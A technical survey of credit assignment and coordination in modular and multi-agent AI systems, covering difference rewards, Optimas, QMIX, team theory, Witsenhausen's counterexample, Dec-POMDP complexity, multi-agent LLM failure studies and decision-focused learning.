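Suppose a city has three delivery zones worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and each zone counts once however many couriers serve it. Couriers 1 and 2 serve zone A and courier 3 serves zone B, so $G = 10 + 6 = 16$. Courier 1 can stay or move:

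| Courier 1 serves | $G$ | $G$ without courier 1 | $D_1$ | Value of the zone served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

If courier 1's reward were the value of the zone it serves, it would stay in A and duplicate courier 2's work. The difference reward is highest in C, which is also where the city gains most.

The reward is factored because courier 1's choice has no effect on the term that leaves courier 1 out. Any change in its choice therefore changes $D_1$ and $G$ by the same amount. The subtraction also removes a lot of noise. If courier 3's van breaks down, $G$ drops by 6 both with and without courier 1, and $D_1$ stays the same.

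Difference rewards are not a fair division of the total, though. While couriers 1 and 2 are both in A, each gets 0, even though one of them has to be there to collect the zone's 10 points. Difference rewards also account for only one courier's change at a time. If couriers 1 and 2 both notice that C is empty and move there together, $G$ falls from 16 to 10.

Tumer and Wolpert describe two variants. The "Wonderful Life" utility replaces the agent's action with a fixed default instead of removing the agent. The "Aristocrat" utility subtracts the average score over all the actions available to the agent. For courier 1 that average is $(16 + 16 + 20)/3 \approx 17.3$, so the courier would get about −1.3 for staying in A and about 2.7 for moving to C.

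They tested these rewards on simulated measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. Each device had a simple learner that decided whether to include it, and the goal was to choose a set whose average error was as close to zero as possible. With 100 devices, learners that received the Aristocrat utility did best, followed by a greedy search that kept any new selection that improved the result, and then by learners that received the group's overall result. The best learners' lead over the search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000.

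The main difficulty is finding out what would have happened without a given part. In the courier example this takes one subtraction, because there is a formula for $G$. Without a formula, engineers have to run the system again with the part removed. A system of ten parts then needs eleven runs for each training example instead of one, and more if the outcome is partly random. Engineers can't rerun a day in a real city, so they have to estimate what would have happened without the part.

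Subtracting the score a system gets without a part may also remove none of the noise. For example, a robot without its perception module delivers no parcels and scores 0 every time, so the module's difference reward is the robot's full score, with all its noise.

### How Optimas learns a reward for each part

A learned model can predict the results of many of these extra runs. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to improve compound AI systems. It compares a part's output with another output the same part could have produced, so it never has to remove the part.

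Optimas gives each part $k$ a local reward function $r_k(x_k, y_k)$, which scores the part's output $y_k$ given its input $x_k$. This function is aligned with the overall score $R$ if, for any two possible outputs $y^+$ and $y^-$,

$$r_k(x_k, y^+) \ge r_k(x_k, y^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^+] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y^-].$$

If one output has a higher local reward than another, it must lead to an overall score that is at least as high on average after the later parts have run. This condition concerns only how the outputs rank. A difference reward also reflects how much they differ in overall score.

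To learn such a function, Optimas first collects preference pairs. For the question rewriter, it samples two rewrites of the same question. It then runs the search tool and the answer writer on each rewrite, several times if their results vary, and averages the final scores, so nobody has to judge the rewrites themselves. If the first rewrite averages 0.7 and the second 0.4, the first becomes $y^+$ and the second $y^-$.

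Next, Optimas trains the local reward function on these pairs with a ranking loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_k(x_k, y^+) - r_k(x_k, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the function gives both outputs the same reward, the loss is about 0.69. If it scores the better output 2 points higher, the loss drops to about 0.13, and if it scores the worse one 2 points higher, the loss rises to about 2.13. All the local reward functions share one language model with 8 billion parameters and differ only in a small final layer.

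Optimas then picks a part at random and changes it to raise its local reward, using a method that suits that part. It tries several wordings for a prompt, uses reinforcement learning for a small trainable model, and samples options for a setting such as the number of passages. It keeps a change only if the system's overall score goes up on a small set of validation examples.

Every accepted change can make the local rewards out of date. If a new answer writer handles long questions better, a rewritten question that used to be too long may now be the best one. So after each change, Optimas collects a few new preference pairs and trains the reward functions a little further on these and some of the old pairs.

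The resulting alignment is far from perfect. On pairs held back from training, the functions ranked the better output higher 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on medical questions to 91% on programming. GPT-4o, asked to judge the outputs using 20 examples, was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

### What Optimas achieved

Wu and colleagues built five systems to test the method. One recommends products to Amazon shoppers, one answers medical research questions (PubMedQA), one searches a biomedical knowledge base (STaRK-Prime), one answers questions that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA), and one writes and tests programs (BigCodeBench).

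They compared Optimas with five other methods. REINFORCE trains a system's models directly on the final score, and LLMSelector chooses which language model each part should use. Hierarchical behaviour cloning (HBC) trains parts to imitate outputs that led to good results. TextGrad revises prompts using a language model's written criticism, and DSPy searches for better prompts. REINFORCE and LLMSelector each suited only one of the systems. All scores are out of 100, but each system has its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a column.

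| Method | Amazon | PubMedQA | STaRK-Prime | HotpotQA | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 21.2 | 57.5 | 40.7 | 33.8 | 36.7 |
| REINFORCE | 21.9 | – | – | – | – |
| LLMSelector | – | 67.9 | – | – | – |
| HBC | 21.6 | 58.8 | 37.0 | 21.2 | 27.8 |
| TextGrad | 20.9 | 57.0 | 41.3 | 24.9 | 35.7 |
| DSPy | 18.2 | 60.3 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 33.8 |
| Optimas | 24.2 | 69.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 38.9 |

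Optimas had the best score on all five systems and was the only method that improved every one. Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline. That figure is slightly high, because they didn't use the highest competing score on two systems. The gain on Amazon is 14.3% over the unoptimized system but 10.7% over REINFORCE, and the gain on BigCodeBench is 9.0% over TextGrad but 6.1% over the unoptimized system. The average is about 10.6% when the highest competing score is used for every system.

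Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The Amazon test had 99 shoppers, so Optimas got about three more recommendations right than the unoptimized system. On BigCodeBench, which had 70 test tasks, the gain was less than two tasks. The improvements of 9 points on STaRK-Prime and almost 6 on HotpotQA are more convincing, although those tests had only about 100 questions each.

Optimas achieved its better results with the equivalent of about 710 full runs per system on average, compared with about 800 for TextGrad and 790 for DSPy. LLMSelector came close on PubMedQA but needed about 2,800 runs. Part of the advantage probably comes from Optimas being able to adjust more of a system. On the Amazon system, TextGrad and DSPy changed only the prompt of the last part, while Optimas could also train the two models before it.

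Aligning local rewards with the overall measure doesn't fix flaws in that measure. The measure for HotpotQA compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, so extra words lower the score. One local reward function learned to favour short outputs, and the optimized prompt then told that part to keep its output short. This is fine if users want short answers, but if they wanted explanations, it would be a case of Goodhart's law, and an accurate local reward would only carry the measure's error into the part.

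### Why changing one part at a time can get stuck

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges to a component-wise optimum, a configuration that no change to a single part can improve. One condition is that each part has exactly one best setting for any given settings of the others. The proof also assumes that every update finds that best setting, which small updates to real parts may not do.

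Even when all of this holds, a component-wise optimum may be a poor result. Suppose two parts can exchange data through an old interface or a new one. The system scores 5 if both use the old interface, 10 if both use the new one, and 0 if they don't match:

| | Part 2 uses old | Part 2 uses new |
|---|---|---|
| **Part 1 uses old** | 5 | 0 |
| **Part 1 uses new** | 0 | 10 |

If both parts start with the old interface, switching only one lowers the score from 5 to 0. A perfectly aligned local reward or a difference reward will therefore keep each part where it is, and the system stays at 5 even though it could score 10. Tumer and Wolpert noted the same limit, that a point can be a maximum along every coordinate without being a maximum in a direction that changes several at once.

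Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a standard limitation of this kind of optimization. Gradient training can get stuck in a similar way, as the chain of perception and planner did when both parameters were zero.

Trying every combination solves the problem only in small systems. If five parts have four settings each, there are 15 ways to change a single part but 1,023 ways to change one or more. Engineers who know which parts share an interface can switch those parts together. They could also build a version of part 2 that reads both formats. The score would stay at 5 until part 1 switched, then rise to 10. But Optimas keeps a change only if it raises the overall score, so it would reject this version of part 2.

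A modular system with fixed interfaces has this problem by design. Its engineers can keep improving each part without ever discovering that a different interface would have been better.

### Value factorization

Value factorization, used in research on teams of game-playing and robotic agents, is another way to make local choices agree with a shared objective. It gives each agent its own value function and combines these into the joint value $Q_{tot}$, the total reward the team can expect after a particular combination of actions. This avoids searching for the best combination directly, which takes a lot of computation because even five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations.

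An early method, VDN, simply added them up, as *Weighted QMIX* (2020) explains. *QMIX* (2018) allows a neural network to combine them in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The function $f_s$ can change with the state $s$ of the environment. Under this condition, if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team gets the best combination of actions according to $Q_{tot}$. Training is end to end, so the team's reward adjusts the individual value functions through the combining network.

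*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that some problems have no such factorization. Choosing between the two interfaces is one of them. If part 1's own value were higher for the new interface, switching to it could never lower the joint value, but it does when part 2 uses the old one. If part 1's value were higher for the old interface, the same contradiction would arise when part 2 uses the new one. QMIX therefore can't represent the table exactly, however long it trains.

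### Training teams of language models on a shared outcome

Developers have begun to train teams of language models in which each model has its own role. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed this work up to May 2026 and found that most of it dates from the previous 18 months.

Many of these projects give every member the same reward. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each examine one region of a medical image and another agent combines their findings into a report. The researchers trained all the agents together by scoring the final report, comparing it with other reports from the same team, and using the result to update every agent. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), a main agent hands search tasks to a sub-agent.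 The two are separate language models on separate servers, and both are trained. The main agent's rewards go into a shared database, and the sub-agent's server uses them to calculate the sub-agent's rewards.

A shared reward also goes to agents that contribute nothing. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, address this with a difference reward for a team of two. They trained a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which uses it to answer a mathematics problem. The Thinker's reward is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the Thinker gets 1 when the Solver is right only with its help, 0 when the result is the same either way, and −1 when the Solver would have been right without it but the team is wrong. The Solver can't be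 rewarded this way, because without it there is no answer to score, so its reward combines the team's score with its score alone.

The results were mixed. In the main comparison of four language models, the difference reward beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points on the MATH500 test. On the AMC23 test, three models gained at least 10 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm, OLMo 3's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The method also used extra computation to check the Solver's solo answers, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Tumer and Wolpert expected a shared reward to cause more trouble as the number of agents grows, so these modest gains are consistent with their view, since a team of two has little noise to remove.

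Counterfactuals are much easier to test in text than in a city. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) presents C3, a method that returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples other messages it could have written, and continues the run from each one. Since the team's record contains everything needed to resume, C3 can compare actual outcomes instead of predictions. Optimas labels its preference pairs in much the same way. *The Trace Is the State* argues that removing an agent instead measures the value of having that agent at all, and that removal also changes what later agents see. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only C3 explicitly estimated the value of individual messages by testing alternatives.

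Other developers train only some of the parts. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) leaves the parameters of all its expert language models unchanged and trains the components around them, including the gates that decide which experts to use and the adapters that let the experts exchange messages. Every gate and agent that takes part in an answer receives the same training signal.

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a system called s3 that trains a search model and freezes the model that writes the answers. The search model's reward is the improvement in the answer over what ordinary document retrieval would have given. This is a difference reward with a fixed default, like the Wonderful Life utility. On medical questions, s3 scored 76.6%, compared with 71.8% for Search-R1, which is trained end to end. The survey concludes that s3 learned search skills that transfer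 better to new subjects. That is plausible, since s3 trained on general questions, but the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the answering model.

The best-documented commercial example is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's announcement describes an orchestrator that splits a task among up to 100 sub-agents, which together can take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies from an earlier stage of the model's training, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations of the outside world.

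Moonshot chose not to train the orchestrator and sub-agents together, because that made training unstable and credit hard to assign. A team can reach the right answer even if one sub-agent makes a mistake, or fail even if most of them do well. Moonshot therefore froze the sub-agents, which leaves only the orchestrator's decisions to credit or blame. But frozen sub-agents can't learn to work better with the orchestrator.

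The orchestrator's reward started with three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to do everything with a single agent. That term alone would also reward launching dozens of pointless sub-agents, so the second term rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. The last term scores the result of the task. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training the orchestrator was rewarded only for the result. The temporary terms got the orchestrator past a configuration that small changes couldn't improve, the same kind of trap as the two interfaces.

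Moonshot also limited the number of steps a task could take, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and then starts three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the count is 11. Splitting the longest job into two parallel halves of 5 steps each reduces the count to 7, but adding sub-agents for the shorter jobs leaves it at 11.

According to Zhang, the next version, K2.6, raised the reported limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Nobody outside the company has reproduced these figures. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but as of May 2026 neither company had disclosed whether it trains them to coordinate.

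## Coordinating parts that share an objective but not their information

Parts of a system that have exactly the same objective can still work together badly, even if nobody made a mistake in training them. Each part observes only some of the facts, and passing them on takes time.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began studying this problem in the 1950s. They used the word "team" for a group whose members have the same objective but different information. Team theory is about finding the best rule for each member to follow and working out how much communication is worth.

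Suppose the delivery robot has separate controllers for its front and rear wheels. Each controller senses obstacles at its own end and turns its wheels left or right. The robot moves diagonally if both pairs of wheels turn the same way, and swings round in a tight circle if they turn opposite ways. It should swing round if both ends are blocked and move diagonally otherwise. The right choice earns 10 points and the wrong one earns nothing. Each end is blocked half the time, independently of the other.

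If the controllers can exchange readings, they earn 10 points every time. Without communication, they can average only 7.5. To be right in the three cases where at most one end is blocked, both controllers must always turn the same way, whatever they sense. But then they also turn the same way when both ends are blocked, which is wrong. Exchanging readings therefore adds 2.5 points on average, so if the delay loses them 3 points, the controllers do better without it. A better search could improve on a component-wise optimum but not on this limit, because no pair of rules averages more than 7.5.

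### When an action is also a message

Radner found that the best rules for a team are linear when the cost is quadratic, the uncertain quantities follow a bell curve, and no member's action affects what another observes. Under a linear rule, each member multiplies its observation by a fixed number and adds a constant. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that linear rules are not always the best when one member's action does affect what another observes.

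In his counterexample, two controllers act in turn to bring a system to zero. Suppose the robot starts at a distance $x_0$ from the centre of its lane, where $x_0$ is random with a standard deviation of 5. The first controller measures $x_0$ exactly, but moving the robot by $u_1$ costs it energy. The second controller moves the robot back by $u_2$ for free, but it measures the new position with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. They share one cost:

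$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[0.04\,u_1^2 + (x_0 + u_1 - u_2)^2\right]$$

If the first controller does nothing, the second has to rely on its inexact measurement, and the average cost is $25/26 \approx 0.96$. If the first controller moves the robot all the way to the centre, the cost is $0.04 \times 25 = 1$. The best linear rules are barely better than doing nothing and also cost about 0.96.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves the robot to exactly +5 or −5, depending on which side it starts on. The average penalty for this move is about 0.40. The second controller then only has to tell +5 from −5, which it almost always gets right, so it can move the robot exactly to the centre. The total penalty is still about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear rules. Mathematicians have not yet found the exact optimum.

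The first controller's action therefore both moves the robot and conveys the robot's position to the second controller. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) calls the motive for conveying this information a "signaling-incentive". *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) reports that, for some settings of the problem, such signalling outperforms every linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

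Testing the first controller on its own would be misleading, as it was for the perception module that reported negative distances. If the robot starts at 2, the controller moves it to 5, farther from the centre. This looks like a mistake unless you know that the move is also a signal.

A direct link between the controllers removes the difficulty if it is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity, because linear rules are then the best again. But *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* explains that with any fixed level of noise on the link, nonlinear rules can still outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) notes that in some cases, signalling through the robot's position alone beats linear rules that use the link.

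### How hard the general problem is

Researchers usually describe larger problems of this kind as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these ingredients:

- a set of states that the environment can be in
- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions
- one reward for the whole team, which also depends on the state and everyone's actions
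- the probability of each combination of observations, one per agent
- a horizon, which is the number of steps the agents act for

Each agent follows a local policy, which maps its own history of observations to an action. A solution is a set of local policies, one per agent, that maximizes expected total reward. With one agent, the problem is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

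In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman asked how hard it is to decide whether some set of policies reaches a given total reward. They assumed a horizon shorter than the number of states. The problem was already known to be PSPACE-complete for one agent, and they proved that it is NEXP-complete for two or more.

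PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square, however long the computation takes. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in exponential time if it is given a supporting solution, which may itself be exponentially long. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

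Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves a NEXP-complete problem, but they only suspect this for PSPACE-complete problems. Bernstein and colleagues expect that exact algorithms for teams need doubly exponential time in the worst case, while exponential time is enough for one agent. For a problem of size $n = 5$, $2^n$ is 32, while $2^{2^n}$ is $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion.

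The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to cover a huge grid with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing the other's square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles clash. To never lose a point, both agents must follow the same valid covering of the entire grid, so finding a perfect policy means solving the puzzle. Picking two squares on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 takes only 40 coin flips, so a task of about 40 steps can contain a puzzle with more than a million squares. A single agent that saw both squares could name any two tiles that fit together.

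The number of policies also grows very fast. With 2 actions and 2 observations, an agent at horizon 3 must choose an action for each of $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ possible histories, one before it observes anything, two after one observation and four after two. With two choices for each history, it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies.

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies for one agent | Pairs of policies for two agents |
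|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

These counts only partly explain why teams are harder. A single controller that received both agents' observations and chose both actions would have even more policies, about 4.4 trillion at horizon 3. But it could work backwards from the last step, choosing the best actions for each history separately. Two agents can't do this, because the best action for one depends on what the other would do after every history it might have had.

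*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains this using belief states. A belief state gives the probability of each state of the environment, given everything observed so far. A single controller always has one, but a team has no common belief state, and this raises the complexity from PSPACE to NEXP.

### What the worst case means in practice

The theorem is about finding the exact optimum in the hardest cases. It doesn't imply that typical tasks are hard or that good approximate policies are hard to find, and the methods developers use to train teams don't look for an exact optimum. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified easier classes of problems, some of which can be solved in polynomial time. In some of the easier classes, one agent's actions don't affect another's part of the environment, as is roughly true in a warehouse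 where each robot has its own aisle.

The theorem rules out a fast general method for finding the best way to coordinate any team that agrees on its objective. This applies to modular systems too, because the difficulty comes from dividing information between parts. Their engineers usually avoid it by fixing in advance what each part sends to the others. This leaves far fewer possibilities to search, but the interface they fix may be worse than one they didn't consider.

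Goldman and Zilberstein found that letting agents communicate didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a channel that makes all observations public turns the team's problem back into a single-agent problem. The two results are compatible if messages are limited or sending them reduces the team's reward, since the agents then also have to plan when to communicate and what to say.

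### What goes wrong in teams of language models

Teams of language models are convenient for studying coordination because researchers can read every message. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected complete records of 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks for building such teams. Human experts read some of the records and sorted the failures into 14 types. A language model then labelled the rest, and its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time.

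Flaws in how people designed or specified the system accounted for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and mistakes in checking the work for 23.5%. Better prompts and workflows raised task success by up to 15.6%, but many of the problems remained.

Most of what is called "misalignment between agents" isn't a conflict of goals. One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine giving every agent everything the others have observed. If the failure would disappear, missing information caused it, as with the two wheel controllers. If the failure would remain, the agents either have different goals or can't do the task.

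By this test, several of the types of failure that Cemri and colleagues found are failures of information, such as losing the history of a conversation or not asking for clarification. But agents withholding information, deliberately or accidentally, accounted for less than 1% of the failures. The type closest to a difference in goals is an agent drifting away from the task, and that agent may just be confused.

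Many other failures seem to be problems of ability. *ToMAS* (2026) describes teams whose agents exchange messages successfully but fail to combine what each knows. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), an agent working on software tasks often ignored another model's advice if an outside rule decided when to consult that model. *MASLab* (2025), which tests many team designs in one codebase, found simpler mistakes. When one design used a small model, 57% of the errors on a set of mathematics problems happened because the model didn't follow the required output format.

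Agents' goals do differ when they work for different people. A buyer's agent serves the buyer well by hiding the most the buyer would pay from the seller's agent, and sharing more information wouldn't resolve the conflict. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent has its own employer and private information. It lists some failures that have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' data, where the agents share a workspace. It also notes that the same act can be loyal to one employer and a failure for another.

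The percentages are only a rough guide to other systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gathered failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and 63% fit none of the 14 types. Labelling is also partly subjective. When three people independently chose the main category for each failure in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

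### One agent compared with several

To find out whether a team does worse than a single agent, researchers have to compare the two on the same budget, not just count the team's failures. A team that makes five times as many model calls may do better just by doing more work.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all agents in a given combination used the same model. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and maximum number of reasoning rounds. In the simplest teams, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the other two designs, one with a coordinator and one without, agents could discuss the task with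 each other.

The table shows the average success rate of single agents and how much higher or lower two of the team designs scored, as a percentage of the single agents' rate.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
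| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but this figure obscures important differences among tasks and designs. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others followed the news and assessed the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks require a sequence of steps that depend on each other. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team lost time by dividing the work unnecessarily, assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

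Kim and colleagues use the term "coordination tax" for what a team loses when it compresses everything its members know into short messages. Teams did more work than a single agent, from 58% more for independent teams to 515% more for teams that combined a coordinator with discussion. Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a tendency, since single agents already succeeded on 63% of office tasks, yet teams that discussed the work without a coordinator did 5.6% better. The statistical model behind the threshold explained only 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to. The software and command-line results are also less certain, because each combination attempted only 20 tasks of each of these kinds, compared with 50 to 100 of the others.

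If the tendency holds, newer models should benefit less from teams on these tasks, since they will pass 45% on their own more often.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly by limiting the total number of thinking tokens, which a model writes as it reasons before answering. They compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

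| Thinking tokens | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the teams' lead at 100 tokens because the models barely reason with so few. At 10,000 tokens, debate nearly caught up with the single agent, but the sequence of agents stayed about 4 points behind.

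They explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent has in front of it, and $M$ a message that some agent writes from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent with $C$ could always write $M$ itself and then do whatever the receiver would have done, so the message can't give the receiver an advantage.

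However, this holds only for an agent that makes perfect use of $C$, and language models don't. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the text with random ones. The single agent was still ahead at 30% replacement, but the sequence of agents was clearly ahead at 70%. Breaking the work into steps apparently helped the models filter out the noise. The theorem also assumes that one agent can have all the information. When facts are spread over thousands of documents, dividing the reading may be the only practical way to gather them, as in the financial tasks.

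### What copies of one model can share

One could reply that the parts of an AI needn't be like separate people. Several copies of one model have the same weights (learned parameters) and can also share their context, which is all the text each copy is working from.

Copies that share weights use words in the same way, and each can predict what another would do with a given observation. But sharing weights doesn't give a copy access to another's observations. If both wheel controllers ran the same model and had each other's exact rules, they would still average 7.5 points. Bernstein and colleagues' result already allows for this predictability, because they assume that one planner chooses all the policies together. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the losses of up to 70% occurred even though every team consisted of copies of one model.

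Sharing weights does not guarantee a shared objective either. Two copies of one model can work for the buyer and the seller in the same negotiation, because their instructions give them different goals. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them less useful for checking each other.

Sharing the full context removes more of the problem. If every copy instantly received everything the others observed, the team would have a common belief state and could plan as one agent. But each copy would have to read all of it, and the total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of copies. If each of 10 copies writes 2,000 tokens in a round and then reads what the other nine wrote, together they write 20,000 tokens and read 180,000. With 100 copies, they write 200,000 and read 19.8 million. Each copy's context also becomes long and full of irrelevant material, which makes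 it harder for the copy to find what it needs.

Most teams therefore share summaries, which can lose information. Copies of a model that start from the same context also begin to differ as soon as each makes its own observations, so they must keep exchanging updates. When the task can wait, this mostly just uses extra computation. But a robot's wheel controllers may have only a few milliseconds to act, and messages between them take just as long to arrive even if the controllers have the same weights.

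## Choosing what the world model is trained for

The delivery robot's traffic forecaster is a simple world model, the part of a system that predicts how the environment will change. Even if the forecaster gets all the information it needs, its designer has to decide what to train it for. A forecaster trained for accuracy may be accurate about things that don't matter to the robot. One trained to raise the robot's score may make false predictions that happen to lead to high scores.

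### Two forecasts for the same two routes

Suppose route A really takes 20 minutes and route B takes 22. Two models forecast the times, and the robot takes whichever route has the lower forecast.

| | Route A | Route B | Average error | Route chosen | Arrival within 25 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 20 | 22 | – | A | Yes |
| Model 1 | 23 | 22 | 1.5 | B | Yes |
| Model 2 | 30 | 32 | 10 | A | No |

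Model 1 has a much smaller error, but it makes the robot choose the slower route. Model 2 is off by 10 minutes on both, so the errors cancel when the robot compares the routes. If the robot only had to choose between A and B, model 2 would be better. But training a model for one decision can make it worse for others. If a customer wants to know whether a parcel can arrive within 25 minutes, model 2 gives the wrong answer.

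### Decision-focused learning

Operations researchers usually fit forecasts first and then put them into an optimization program. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, warns that better forecasts don't in general lead to better decisions. Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecaster on regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. Here the regret is 2 minutes for model 1 and 0 for model 2.

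Regret is hard to train on directly, because a small change to a forecast rarely changes the robot's choice, so no gradient gets back to the forecaster. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas, who call their approach "smart predict, then optimize", replaced regret with a loss that does have a useful slope. If $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the forecasts for the two routes, their loss for this choice works out as

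$$L = \max\big(0,\; 2 - 2(\hat b - \hat a)\big),$$

where the first 2 is the true difference between the routes. Model 1 gets a loss of 4, and training would lower its forecast for A and raise its forecast for B. The loss reaches zero as soon as the forecast for A is at least 1 minute shorter. Model 2 already has a loss of zero, and so would a model that predicted 300 and 302 minutes. Nothing in this loss corrects the overall level of the forecasts.

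Elmachtoub and Grigas covered problems with a linear objective and a convex set of options, according to *Decision-Focused Surrogate Modeling for Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (2024). Other researchers have built optimization problems into neural networks as layers, so that they can backpropagate the decision's loss to the forecaster.

The approach also affects which data to collect. Liu notes that collecting data where forecasts are most uncertain is unsuitable when the aim is a good decision. Suppose a third route takes between 35 and 60 minutes. Its travel time is the most uncertain of the three, but measuring it more precisely could never make that route the best choice.

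### Objective mismatch

Model-based reinforcement learning has the same problem over many steps. A system learns a world model from experience and then uses it to plan its actions. Engineers usually train the model to predict the next state, and hope that plans that work in the model will also work in reality. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

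In one study, researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They compared each model's accuracy with the reward that a planner earned by using it. When they measured accuracy on data from expert runs, more accurate models tended to earn more. When they measured it over the whole range of possible situations, there was no clear relationship. So a model's usefulness for planning depends heavily on which situations it predicts accurately.

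Next, the researchers looked for a model that was accurate but bad for planning. They took a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on held-out data rose slightly, so the usual accuracy test wouldn't detect the problem. Ordinary training may rarely produce a model this bad, since the researchers were searching for one.

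A more ordinary cause of mismatch is a model that is too small to predict everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model that predicts camera images. Most pixels belong to the background, so the model can lower its error most by predicting the background well. It may then miss small moving objects, which for a delivery robot could include a child running into the road.

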